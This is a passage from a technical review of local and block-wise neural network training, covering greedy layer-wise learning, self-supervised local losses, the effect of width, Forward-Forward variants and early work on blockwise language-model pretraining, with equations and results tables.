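The correction can be small. The early layers' weights before and after joint training had an average correlation between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with at most 0.13 between the trained and random starting weights. However, Allen-Zhu and Li added a penalty that kept the early layers near the greedy solution during joint training. The high correlation shows that a good solution exists close to the greedy one, but unrestricted training might not end up there.

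They also trained VGG and residual networks strictly layer by layer with linear heads. In networks of moderate width, about 64 channels, accuracy stopped improving after the third layer. But in Belilovsky and colleagues' linear-head network on ImageNet, top-5 accuracy rose almost in a straight line over the first five layers. That network's layers started at 256 channels, so width may explain some of the difference, as the second unit in the XOR example would suggest.

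None of this proves that local training must fail. The lower bounds cover kernels, fixed features and networks with one hidden layer, but not layer-by-layer training. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that they do not believe layer-by-layer training without a deep head can learn their targets in polynomial time. They explicitly exclude Belilovsky and colleagues' method, which they count as hierarchical learning because of its auxiliary networks.

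That exception matters because a head with hidden layers can do some of the correcting itself. In the polynomial example, a head with one quadratic hidden layer could fit the term $\alpha(x_1^4 + x_3)^2$, so the layer below would no longer have to distort its own feature to fit that term. The head only has to fit the complex part of the target well enough during training that the block doesn't have to. This may be why two-block ResNet-152 lost no accuracy on ImageNet with a small nonlinear head, while the two-block networks with linear heads lost up to ten points on CIFAR-100. However, the datasets and the positions of the cuts also differ.

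The theorem also assumes that the greedy feature starts out nearly right. In the XOR example it is entirely wrong, since no small adjustment turns $c$ into $a + b$. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier experiments, in which end-to-end training also failed once they removed the information gap and the lower layers needed large corrections. The argument applies to blocks trained to predict the final target, so it reveals little about local losses with a different goal, such as self-supervised losses that use no labels.

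## Self-supervised training with isolated layers

A self-supervised loss takes its training signal from the data instead of from labels. One common version makes two distorted copies of each input and rewards features that stay the same in both. Such a local loss doesn't require a block to solve the final task straight away, so it puts less pressure on the block to discard information that its own head can't use.

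In the earlier three-bit example, a single linear unit trained with a linear classifier to predict $a \text{ XOR } b$ keeps only the third bit, $c$. A self-supervised version uses no labels. It makes two copies of each input and, in each copy, flips $a$ and $b$ with probability 10% each and $c$ with probability 30%. The unit's outputs on the two copies have a correlation of 0.64 if it carries any mixture of $a$ and $b$, but only 0.16 if it carries $c$. Training the unit to maximize this correlation therefore makes it drop $c$. Later layers can recover the label from any mixture that includes both $a$ and $b$.

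If we swap the flip rates, however, the unit keeps $c$ again. The distortions now determine what the layer keeps, so the method works only if they damage irrelevant details more than relevant ones.

### Predicting neighbouring patches

Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, used neighbouring parts of an image instead of distorted copies. Their method, Greedy InfoMax, cuts each image into overlapping patches and trains each block to pick out the features of a nearby patch from among those of random patches. If $z_t$ is a block's output for one patch and $z_{t+k}$ its output for the patch $k$ rows further down, the block's loss is

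$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^{\top} W_k z_t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j^{\top} W_k z_t)}\right].$$

The sum over $j$ covers the true patch and the random ones. The matrices $W_k$ are trained along with the block and are not needed afterward. This is the InfoNCE loss, a standard contrastive loss, applied to each block separately.

A block that guesses at random among $N$ candidates has a loss of $\log N$ for each $k$. The amount by which a block's loss falls below $\log N$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two patches' features. The loss rewards only information that nearby patches share, and with 16 random patches the bound can't exceed about 4 bits. Löwe and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the loss's effect when they describe it as making each block preserve as much information about its input as possible.

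They split a ResNet-50 into three blocks, trained it on STL-10, and fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features of the self-supervised networks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy InfoMax, all blocks at once | 81.9% |
| Greedy InfoMax, one block after another | 79.8% |
| Same type of loss, end to end | 80.5% |
| Supervised, end to end | 71.4% |
| Supervised, greedy | 65.2% |
| Untrained network | 27.0% |

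The lead over end-to-end training means little, because the end-to-end result had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs. The low supervised scores probably reflect STL-10's small number of labelled images, since only the self-supervised methods could use its large unlabelled set. A more informative result is that isolating the blocks lowered the supervised score by 6.2 points but did not lower the self-supervised score. However, *The Price of Locality* (2026) points out that each block contains tens of convolutional layers, all trained by ordinary backpropagation.

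### Overlapping blocks

The method did less well on ImageNet. Xiong, Ren and Urtasun (2020), in *LoCo*, applied the same isolation to SimCLR, a stronger contrastive method that matches two distorted versions of an image against the other images in the batch. They then let neighbouring blocks overlap. Each local loss in LoCo trains two consecutive stages of the network, so a middle stage receives gradients both from its own loss and from the loss one stage up. Linear classifiers on the frozen features scored:

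| Network | End to end | Isolated stages | LoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, four stages, 800 epochs | 69.8% | 64.7% | 69.5% |
| Modified ResNet, six stages, 100 epochs | 66.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

No derivative in LoCo crosses more than two stages. But each stage's weights depend on the stage above, whose weights depend on the next, so information about the top loss can still reach the lower stages over many updates. LoCo is therefore less local than Greedy InfoMax, much as MAN++ is less local than decoupled greedy learning.

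The overlap may not be the main reason for the improvement. In 100-epoch runs on ResNet-50, end-to-end training scored 65.7% and isolated stages 60.9%. Giving each stage's head one convolutional block that shrinks the image raised the isolated version to 65.1%, and overlapping the stages then added only 1.1 points. Extra fully connected layers in the heads helped both methods equally, so the gap stayed at 4.8 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that early stages have receptive fields too small for the contrastive task, and that the convolutional block helps by enlarging them.

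The isolated features also transferred less well. With the ResNet-50 frozen after 800 epochs, they scored 5.5 points lower than end-to-end features on object detection in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, while LoCo's features scored 0.3 points lower.

### Barlow Twins in four blocks

Contrastive losses need other images to compare against. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, removed that need. Their network processes two distorted views of every image in a batch, and a small extra network, the projector, turns its features into a longer vector. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation over the batch between output $i$ for the first view and output $j$ for the second. The loss is

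$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term makes each output respond the same way to both views. The second makes different outputs uncorrelated, so they don't all carry the same feature. In the three-bit example with two units, the first term removes $c$ and the second stops the units from carrying the same mixture of $a$ and $b$. The two units together then keep both bits, and later layers can compute the label exactly. On ImageNet, removing the second term lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 57.3%, and removing the first reduced it to chance.

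Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, gave each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 its own Barlow Twins loss, with no overlap. Their ImageNet results show what each part of the recipe added:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One block after another | 67.12% |
| All blocks at once | 68.84% |
| Also expand each block's output to 2,048 channels before the projector | 70.15% |
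| Also add noise between blocks | 70.48% |
| End to end | 71.57% |

They also trained the blocks with labels. The early blocks then classified better than their self-supervised counterparts, but the later blocks did worse because the early ones had lost information. InfoPro tries to prevent this loss.

Most of the accuracy loss came from the first block. When Siddiqui and colleagues took that block from an end-to-end network and trained the other three in sequence, accuracy rose from 67.12% to 70.07%, closing about two thirds of the gap with end-to-end training. Merging the first two blocks during simultaneous training also raised accuracy, by 1.3 points. They conclude that the gap grows as the blocks get smaller and that their approach would not work one layer at a time.

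Using larger filters to give the early heads a wider view of the image improved the early blocks but hurt the last one. This is hard to reconcile with LoCo, where Xiong and colleagues had found that a wider view helped. The two papers use different losses and heads, and it is unclear from either paper which difference matters.

The blockwise network was also less robust. On ImageNet-C, which is ImageNet with blur, noise and other corruptions, its error was 65.7%, compared with 62.8% for end-to-end training. This gap was more than twice as large as the gap on clean images.

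Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that reconstructing hidden parts of an image might suit blockwise training. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (Römer and Dickscheid, 2026) tested this idea on short videos of human actions. They split a 12-layer transformer into blocks, hid 90% of each clip, and trained each block with its own decoder to reconstruct the missing parts. With four or six blocks, linear probes scored at most two percentage points lower than with end-to-end training for the smaller model and four points lower for the larger one.

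With blockwise training, probes could decode action categories from earlier blocks than with end-to-end training, but the last blocks added almost nothing. CKA between successive later blocks exceeded 0.98, so these blocks hardly changed the features they received, although there was still room to improve. Römer and Dickscheid caution that their blockwise networks also had losses at intermediate depths, which may explain the early features better than the isolation does.

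### One layer at a time in wider networks

In October 2026, Mansur and Zylberberg revisited the case that Siddiqui and colleagues had expected to fail, in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*. Each block is a single convolutional layer, and the layers train one after another. Mansur and Zylberberg expected width to help because a wider layer has more room for features that only later layers can use, much as a second unit did in the XOR example.

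Their four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels at the base width, and their eight-layer network has two layers of each size. They multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.25 to 32 (up to 16 for the deeper network) and trained on CIFAR-10 with the Barlow Twins loss. End-to-end training ran for 1,000 epochs, and greedy training split the same total equally between the layers. To test the features, they classified each image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features.

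Widening the four-layer network from 1 to 32 times the base width raised final accuracy by 14.76 points under greedy training and 7.97 points under end-to-end training, on average over three runs. Greedy training finished ahead at the largest width in all three. The table gives final accuracies by width, apparently from a single run. The last column is for a learning rate that falls gradually to zero:

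| Width | Greedy | End to end | End to end, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 50.4% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 1× | 63.6% | 67.7% | 66.6% |
| 2× | 67.7% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| 4× | 72.0% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| 8× | 75.4% | 77.3% | 77.9% |
| 16× | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| 32× | 78.3% | 75.4% | 77.1% |

### A lower loss but worse features

At 32×, the end-to-end network finished with a lower Barlow Twins loss than the greedy one, yet it classified worse. This can happen because the loss contains no information about classes. Once the features distinguish the main kinds of image, the network can lower its loss further by finding other details that survive the distortions, whether or not they relate to the classes. In the three-bit example with the flip rates swapped, the unit that carries $c$ has a lower loss than a mixture of $a$ and $b$, although the mixture would be more useful. The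 loss also applies to the projector's output, while the classifier uses the features below it, and one can improve without the other.

To see what had changed in the features, Mansur and Zylberberg used two measures from Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*. Let $X$ hold the centred features of $N$ images, one per row, and let $Z$ hold their classes, coded as nine uncorrelated variables with variance 1. Define the covariances $\Psi = X^{\top}X/N$, $\Omega = Z^{\top}Z/N$ and $\Phi = X^{\top}Z/N$. Signal-signal factorisation $f$ and signal-noise factorisation $s$ are then

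$$f = \frac{[\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})]^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Omega)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^{\top}\Phi)}, \qquad s = \frac{[\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})]^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Omega)\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Phi^{\top}(\Psi - \Phi\Omega^{-1}\Phi^{\top})\Phi\big)}.$$

With equally common classes, these reduce to something easier to read. The ten class averages vary along at most nine perpendicular directions. If $v_i$ is the variance of the averages along direction $i$, and $n_i$ is the variance within classes along the same direction, then

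$$f = \frac{(\sum_i v_i)^2}{9\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad s = \frac{(\sum_i v_i)^2}{9\sum_i v_i n_i}.$$

$f$ measures how evenly the differences between classes are spread over the available directions. It is 1 if all nine directions contribute equally and $1/9$ if one direction accounts for all the differences. The second measure, $s$, compares the differences between classes with the variation within them, and equals $v/n$ if every direction is alike.

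Wakhloo and colleagues derived both from the error of a simple readout that compares the average features of two groups. With many training examples, and under a Gaussian approximation, its average error over random two-way tasks is

$$E = \frac{1}{\pi}\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac1f + \frac1s - 1}.$$

For $s = 4$, the error is 15% if $f = 1$ and 27% if $f = 0.5$.

In the four-layer networks, $f$ rose with width up to 32× under greedy training. Under end-to-end training it rose only up to 4× and then fell, and $f$ became higher under greedy training at around 8×. The other measure, $s$, generally rose with width under both methods, but levelled off after 16× under end-to-end training. Greedy training had the higher $s$ at 16× and 32×.

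At 32×, the end-to-end network's $f$ peaked at epoch 160 and its $s$ at epoch 220, and both then declined. Under greedy training, both measures rose with every added layer and ended above those peaks. This suggests that greedy training produced better-organised features and did not just avoid the late decline.

It doesn't show that the geometry caused the higher accuracy. At 8×, greedy training already had the higher $f$ but classified about two points worse. The formula also describes a different readout from the vote among neighbours. A linear classifier that can rescale the directions could undo much of the unevenness that $f$ penalises.

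### How far width compensates

In the accuracy table, greedy training at 2× width matches end-to-end training at 1×, greedy at 4× nearly matches end-to-end at 2×, and greedy at 16× nearly matches end-to-end at 8×. Over most of the range, then, networks with isolated layers seem to need about twice the width to reach similar accuracy, which roughly quadruples the number of weights.

The gap stayed between 3.9 and 5.0 points at every width up to 4×, and closed only once end-to-end accuracy had begun to level off near 78%. This could be because the small dataset and shallow network limit accuracy, so any method that was still improving would catch up. At 32×, the network has about 400 million weights but is trained on only 50,000 images.

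Much of greedy training's lead at 32× comes from a late decline in the end-to-end network's accuracy. In the example run, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.43% at epoch 260 and then fell to 75.39%. Greedy training peaked at 78.29% at epoch 920 and stayed near that level. Comparing the peaks reduces the lead from 2.9 points to 0.9. The falling learning rate also prevents most of the decline. With that schedule, the end-to-end network reached 77.9% at 8×, where it has a sixteenth of the weights it has at 32×.

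Greedy training may also have benefited from its schedule. Each layer trained for 250 epochs, about when the end-to-end network performed best, and then froze. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing may preserve class structure that longer training would erode. If so, part of the advantage comes from stopping early rather than from local credit assignment.

They chose the training settings to suit end-to-end training and applied them unchanged to greedy training, which should make the comparison conservative. But they chose these settings at widths of 1× and 8×, and tested optimisers and learning rates for only 200 epochs, so they could not have seen a decline that began after epoch 260 at 32×. The settings therefore probably favoured end-to-end training at moderate widths, but not necessarily at 32×, where it lost.

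The eight-layer results are weaker evidence for the claim. Widening the network from 1× to 16× raised final accuracy by 12.01 points under greedy training and by 0.07 points under end-to-end training, but greedy training still finished slightly behind. The end-to-end gain was so small because accuracy again declined late in training, and the end-to-end network's best accuracy during training remained higher. With the SimCLR loss, the four-layer gap shrank from 2.3 points at 1× to 0.3 at 32×. On CIFAR-100, however, the widest greedy network outperformed end-to-end training. The SimCLR and CIFAR-100 results each come from a single run.

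In Römer and Dickscheid's experiment, the gap was larger in the model with twice the width. They kept the decoders the same size in both models, so the wider one had to pass its features through a relatively tighter bottleneck, and they warn against inferring a general trend from two models trained on a modest dataset. A fairer test of width would enlarge the decoders along with the layers and use enough data that the end-to-end network keeps improving.

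## The Forward-Forward algorithm and its limits with depth

The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer to respond strongly to a correct version of an input and weakly to a deliberately wrong one. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and sends no derivatives between layers. Training with the Barlow Twins loss also uses two versions of an input at each layer, but both are distorted views of the same image.

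### One update, step by step

The first pass uses a positive example, such as an image with its correct label. The second uses a negative example, such as the same image with a wrong label. In each pass, a layer with activities $h$ computes its goodness, the sum of their squares:

$$G(h) = \sum_i h_i^2.$$

The layer treats $\sigma(G - \theta)$ as the probability that the example is positive, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\theta$ is a threshold. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the activities for the two examples, its loss is

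$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(G(h^+) - \theta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\theta - G(h^-)\big).$$

Take a layer with three ReLU units and a threshold of 4. Let $h^+ = (2, 1, 0)$ and $h^- = (1, 2, 1)$. The goodness is 5 for the positive example and 6 for the negative one, so the layer ranks them the wrong way round. The loss is $0.31 + 2.13 = 2.44$. Because the derivative of $G$ is $2h$, the directions that lower the loss are

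$$2\,(1-\sigma(1))\,h^+ = (1.08,\ 0.54,\ 0), \qquad -2\,\sigma(2)\,h^- = (-1.76,\ -3.52,\ -1.76).$$

Multiplying each of these by the layer's input gives the weight update. The rule is therefore Hebbian on positive examples and anti-Hebbian on negative ones, and its strength depends on how wrong the layer was. If the two inputs have length one and are at right angles, a step of 0.1 changes the goodness to 5.55 and 4.07, and the loss falls to 0.92.

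In this example, the step makes $h^+$ longer and $h^-$ shorter without changing their directions. Real positive and negative examples overlap heavily because they differ only in the label, so an update for one also affects the other, and the directions change.

If the next layer copied its input, it would reproduce the goodness values 5.55 and 4.07 without learning anything. The algorithm prevents this by rescaling each activity vector to a fixed length before passing it on. The next layer receives $(0.89, 0.45, 0)$ and $(0.41, 0.82, 0.41)$, which have the same goodness, so it can distinguish them only by direction.

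*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks, each with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Because the output weights are fixed, the method needs no weight transport.

### Labels and predictions

Brenig and Timofte (2023), in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*, explain that in a ten-class task the label replaces the first ten pixels of the input image, with a one at the position of the class and zeros elsewhere. To classify a new image, the network tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest goodness over several layers. A faster method fits a linear classifier to the hidden activities and needs only one pass. Hinton also proposed a version without labels, in which the negative examples combine parts of different images.

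*DeeperForward* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton's small networks reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. The results can depend a good deal on the threshold. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, 2023) found that a better threshold changed the test error by up to 8%.

### Sparse features that transfer poorly

*Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (Tosato, Basile and colleagues, 2023) found that each class activates its own small group of units while most others stay inactive. Some groups share units, and classes absent from training can also activate groups. Backpropagation produced this sparsity with the goodness loss but not with an ordinary classification loss, so the sparsity seems to come from the objective rather than from local training.

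This may be because each unit's change is proportional to its own activity, so strong units gain most and silent ones gain nothing. In the example above, the positive input changes the first unit twice as much as the second and does not change the third. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (Yang, 2023) analysed this for a single layer. On MNIST, most updates made the activities sparser for more than half of the examples, both positive and negative.

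Well-separated groups can be useful. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses them to recognise inputs unlike the training data. But they seem to be poor features for a new task. Brenig and Timofte trained networks with four layers of 2,000 units to detect how far an image had been rotated, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features to predict the original classes:

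| Training on rotations | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 76.3% | 49.2% | 43.9% |
| Backpropagation, cross-entropy | 96.8% | 78.8% | 50.2% |
| Backpropagation, goodness loss at the output | 96.7% | 78.0% | 52.2% |
| Backpropagation, goodness loss at every layer | 68.7% | 67.1% | 48.2% |

Both methods learned the rotation task almost perfectly on MNIST, but the Forward-Forward features were worse for recognising digits than raw pixels, from which a linear classifier gets about 92% accuracy.

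The last two rows show that a goodness loss at the output does little harm, but the same loss at every layer ruins transfer on MNIST, even though gradients flow through the whole network. On SVHN, the per-layer loss accounts for a little over a third of the drop. Brenig and Timofte suggest that a layer with its own loss discards information that doesn't help reduce that loss, much as the greedy block did in the XOR example.

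### Is the objective or the locality to blame?

Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025), in *Mono-Forward*, tried to separate the effect of the goodness objective from the effect of local training. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and its CIFAR-10 accuracies were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 48.6% |
| Goodness loss at the output, gradients through all layers | 50.1% |
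| Same, comparing the correct label with all nine wrong ones | 53.3% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 58.4% |

The original method compares the correct label with one wrong label at a time. With every wrong label included, and no threshold, the loss becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i} e^{G_i - G^+}\Big) = -\log \frac{e^{G^+}}{e^{G^+} + \sum_i e^{G_i}},$$

where $G^+$ is the goodness for the correct label and $G_i$ the goodness for wrong label $i$. This is ordinary cross-entropy, with goodness values as class scores. So the third row is already end-to-end training with cross-entropy, and the remaining five points probably come from putting the label in the pixels or from using squared activity as a score. Normalisation seems not to be the culprit, because removing it lowered accuracy to 49.5%.

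The share of the gap caused by locality is less certain. A second table in the paper gives 53.7% for the second row, which would attribute about half of the gap to local training. The paper's own method, also called Mono-Forward, drops goodness and trains a linear classifier on each layer. It reached 58.3%, compared with 58.9% for backpropagation in the same table. Local training therefore loses almost no accuracy here once the objective is better, but locality can do little harm in a network with only two layers.

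### An error floor in the bound

Wu, Liu and Chen address depth directly in *The Price of Locality*, from September 2026. They study a residual network with $L$ layers,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \frac1L\,\phi\big(\mathrm{LN}(W_\ell h_{\ell-1})\big),$$

where LN is layer normalisation, which gives a vector mean 0 and variance 1. They first consider training one layer while the others stay frozen. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss the layer can reach near its starting weights, they prove that

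$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)$$

for some positive $\mu$. The gradient can't vanish before the loss reaches its minimum, so each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

When all the layers train together, each update also changes the inputs of the layers above. Let $V_k$ be the average of $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*$ over the layers after $k$ steps. The bound is then

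$$V_k \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\mu}{2}\Big)^k V_0 + O\!\left(\frac{e^{2\rho}\beta}{\mu^2}\right),$$

where $\beta$ limits the curvature of the losses and $\rho$ measures how strongly later layers can amplify a change. The first term shrinks to zero, but the second remains however long training lasts. This is the error floor.

The proof assumes bounded activities, a smooth goodness function, limited sensitivity to changes in the inputs, and a threshold that rises slowly. It also requires that the examples' gradients differ enough at the start and that the weights stay near their initial values. These last two conditions suit very wide networks in the lazy regime, but Wu and colleagues do not establish that they still hold during long training in which the features change.

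The floor is also only an upper bound, as they acknowledge, so the true error could be lower. There is some reason to expect the error to reach zero. The first layer converges by the single-layer result, because its inputs are the data and never change. The second layer's inputs then settle, so it can converge too, and so on up the network. With exact gradients, this argument implies that deeper layers take longer to converge but have no permanent error floor. The argument resembles Belilovsky and colleagues' convergence proof for decoupled greedy learning. It is also consistent with *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a study of training behaviour in which deeper layers reached a given accuracy later than shallow ones.

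Wu and colleagues' evidence that the error has a real floor comes from a toy model with 2 to 16 layers. The error fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then more slowly from a level that depended on depth. It is hard to tell from a finite run like this whether the error has reached a floor or is still converging slowly.

### Similarities that contract with depth

The second explanation concerns the features. Let $\Sigma_\ell$ be the feature kernel of layer $\ell$, computed from normalised activities so that an entry of 1 means that two inputs look identical. If every entry is 1, the matrix has rank one and no readout can tell the inputs apart. Write $J$ for this all-ones matrix. The theorem says that

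$$\lVert \Sigma_\ell - J \rVert \le C\, e^{-|\lambda|\ell/2}\, \lVert \Sigma_0 - J \rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ is the average rate at which a layer stretches or shrinks small differences between inputs, and $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the weights.

Such a collapse would be especially harmful for Forward-Forward. With squared goodness, a layer's error signal is always a multiple of its own activities, so inputs with nearly the same activities get error signals along nearly the same line. Backpropagation sends error back from the output, so two inputs that produce similar activities in a layer but have different labels can still get different signals.

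However, the theorem relies on strong assumptions: $\lambda$ is negative, the similarities are already close to $J$, and the weights of different layers are independent draws from one distribution. The last assumption describes an untrained network, and the theorem does not involve the Forward-Forward loss. A network about to be trained by backpropagation could meet the same conditions. The theorem therefore proves a tendency that training would have to overcome, but only suggests that local training fails to overcome it, which experiments would need to support.

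Wu and colleagues prove that, under backpropagation, the error signals at every layer span as many directions as those at the output. The effective rank of these signals, a softer count of directions, is at least $e^{-8\bar\rho}$ times its value at the output. The proof assumes that the map from a layer's activities to the final layer's is nearly the same for every input, and that it stretches or shrinks no direction by more than a factor of $e^{\bar\rho}$. With ten classes, the output errors span at most nine directions, so the bound on effective rank is useful only if $\bar\rho$ is below about 0.27. In untrained networks with random inputs, the largest difference between one input's map and the average fell from 1.14 with 4 layers to 0.21 with 64. This makes the first assumption plausible at the start of training, but not necessarily later.

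Wu and colleagues then add up the extra error directions over all layers. They conclude that the total grows in proportion to depth under backpropagation but stays below a constant under Forward-Forward. The constant is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt r}{1-\sqrt r}, \qquad r = e^{\lambda}.$$

But each layer in their network adds only $1/L$ of its output, so in a deeper network each layer changes the similarities less, and $|\lambda|$ should shrink roughly as $1/L$. If $|\lambda| = 2/L$, for example, the expression is about 9.5 for 10 layers and 99.5 for 100. The supposed constant then also grows with depth, so the bounds do not establish the claimed contrast with backpropagation.

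### What happens in deeper networks

The experiments make a stronger case than the theorems. Wu and colleagues cut a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks, gave each block a goodness loss, and let gradients flow freely inside it. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Blocks | Accuracy | Effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
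| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Removing the barriers between layers recovers about 26 of the 33 accuracy points that separate Forward-Forward from backpropagation. Locality therefore accounts for most of the gap in this deeper network, whereas it accounted for half at most in Gong and colleagues' two-layer network. The diversity of the error signals can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rises by 14 points between two-layer and four-layer blocks while the effective rank stays at about 5.

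A separate test suggests that diversity plays a partial role. In a three-layer network, making all the singular values of each update equal raised Forward-Forward's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, much as Muon helped feedback alignment. Backpropagation was still 21 points more accurate.

In residual networks with 18 to 56 layers, backpropagation scored 95% to 96% on CIFAR-10, methods in the style of local classification scored 5 to 8 points lower, and goodness-based methods scored only 31% to 42%. This comparison probably understates what goodness-based methods can do, since Hinton's small networks reached 59%. *The Trifecta* (Dooms, Tsang and Oramas, 2023) reports 83.5% for a 12-layer variant, although that variant used backpropagation inside two-layer blocks.

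The gap was widest in language modelling. These are perplexities for transformers trained on web text, with more data for larger models:

| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-Forward stopped improving after 51 million parameters. Local cross-entropy kept improving, but its perplexity rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times that of backpropagation.

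### Variants that go deeper

Lorberbom, Gat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Layer Collaboration in the Forward-Forward Algorithm* that training layers independently prevents them from building complex features together, so they change the algorithm to share information between layers. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, however, the modified algorithm scored 48.4% on CIFAR-10, no better than the original.

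Changing the goodness function has helped more. Sun and colleagues argue that squared activity lets a few strong units dominate while inactive ones get no updates. Their method, DeeperForward, uses mean activity instead, so every active unit gets the same gradient. They say this also reactivates inactive units, but an inactive ReLU has zero slope, so an exact gradient would help only weakly active units. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean, which removes the goodness from the next layer's input.

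With this change, a 17-layer residual network reached 86.2% on CIFAR-10, up from 79.4% with squared goodness. A similar network trained with backpropagation reached 94.0%, but it also used data augmentation. Networks with 33 and 100 layers did not improve the result significantly.

DeeperForward assigns each class its own group of channels in every layer. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) points out that the number of channels must then grow with the number of classes, which is impractical for ImageNet. The method it proposes removes this dependence, and Gong and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 90.6% with 11 layers.

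In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (May 2026), Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu point out that the squared activity of each channel ignores which channels are active together. Suppose two channels each have activity 1 at one of two positions in an image and 0 at the other. Each channel's mean squared activity is 0.5 whether or not they are active at the same position, but the mean square of their sum is 2 if they are and 1 if they aren't. Jiang and colleagues add squared sums of this kind, with learned weights, and measure them over regions of different sizes.

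In a 16-layer network, this raised accuracy from 64.9% to 71.6% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Adding a correction between groups of layers raised it to 73.0%, compared with 87.6% for backpropagation. DeeperForward reached only 13% in the same tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, the full method reached 50.3%, four points below backpropagation.

Using backpropagation inside blocks of four layers raised the ImageNet-100 score to 84.0%. It also used less memory than training every layer separately (8.7 gigabytes versus 10.2) because fewer layers needed their own goodness calculation. Full backpropagation used 16.8 gigabytes.

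### Forward-Forward or local classification?

The variants that work best keep little of Hinton's procedure. Their results on CIFAR-100 follow the same trend, although the networks differ:

| Method | Wrong labels as input | How a layer scores the classes | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Forward-Forward | Yes | Total squared activity, one label at a time | Did not converge | 31.8% |
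| DeeperForward | No | Mean activity of a fixed channel group | 53.1% | 58.0% |
| Mono-Forward | No | Trained classifier on the activities | 63.3% | 70.4% |
| Covariance-aware goodness | No | Trained classifier on squared activities | 70.8% | 70.2% |

DeeperForward trains every layer with cross-entropy and a single forward pass. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* calls the name of a closely related variant "something of a misnomer" because the variant no longer needs bad examples. When the readout is also trainable, the goodness function is an auxiliary head with an unusual first step. Jiang and colleagues describe their training as a form of decoupled greedy learning.

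These methods are therefore better classed as local classification, and their accuracy is weak evidence about whether contrasting right and wrong labels can train a deep network. The standard for local classifiers is also demanding. Belilovsky and colleagues had already scaled one-layer blocks to the full thousand-class ImageNet in 2018, while Jiang and colleagues leave that dataset to future work.

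## Pretraining language models in isolated blocks

A language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, so greedy block-wise training applies to it directly, with each auxiliary head predicting the next token. Researchers usually report the loss in nats per token, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned that token a probability of $1/e$, about 37%, would have a loss of 1 nat. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10%.

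### Small Transformers

In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) used local training mainly to save time. They trained a four-layer Transformer with 6 million parameters on the One Billion Word benchmark and counted only the computation that has to happen in sequence, as if every block had its own processor. To reach a loss of 5.0, local training needed about a quarter of backpropagation's sequential computation. To reach a loss of 3.9, only overlapping blocks, which share a layer as in LoCo, were still faster than backpropagation, by a factor of about two.

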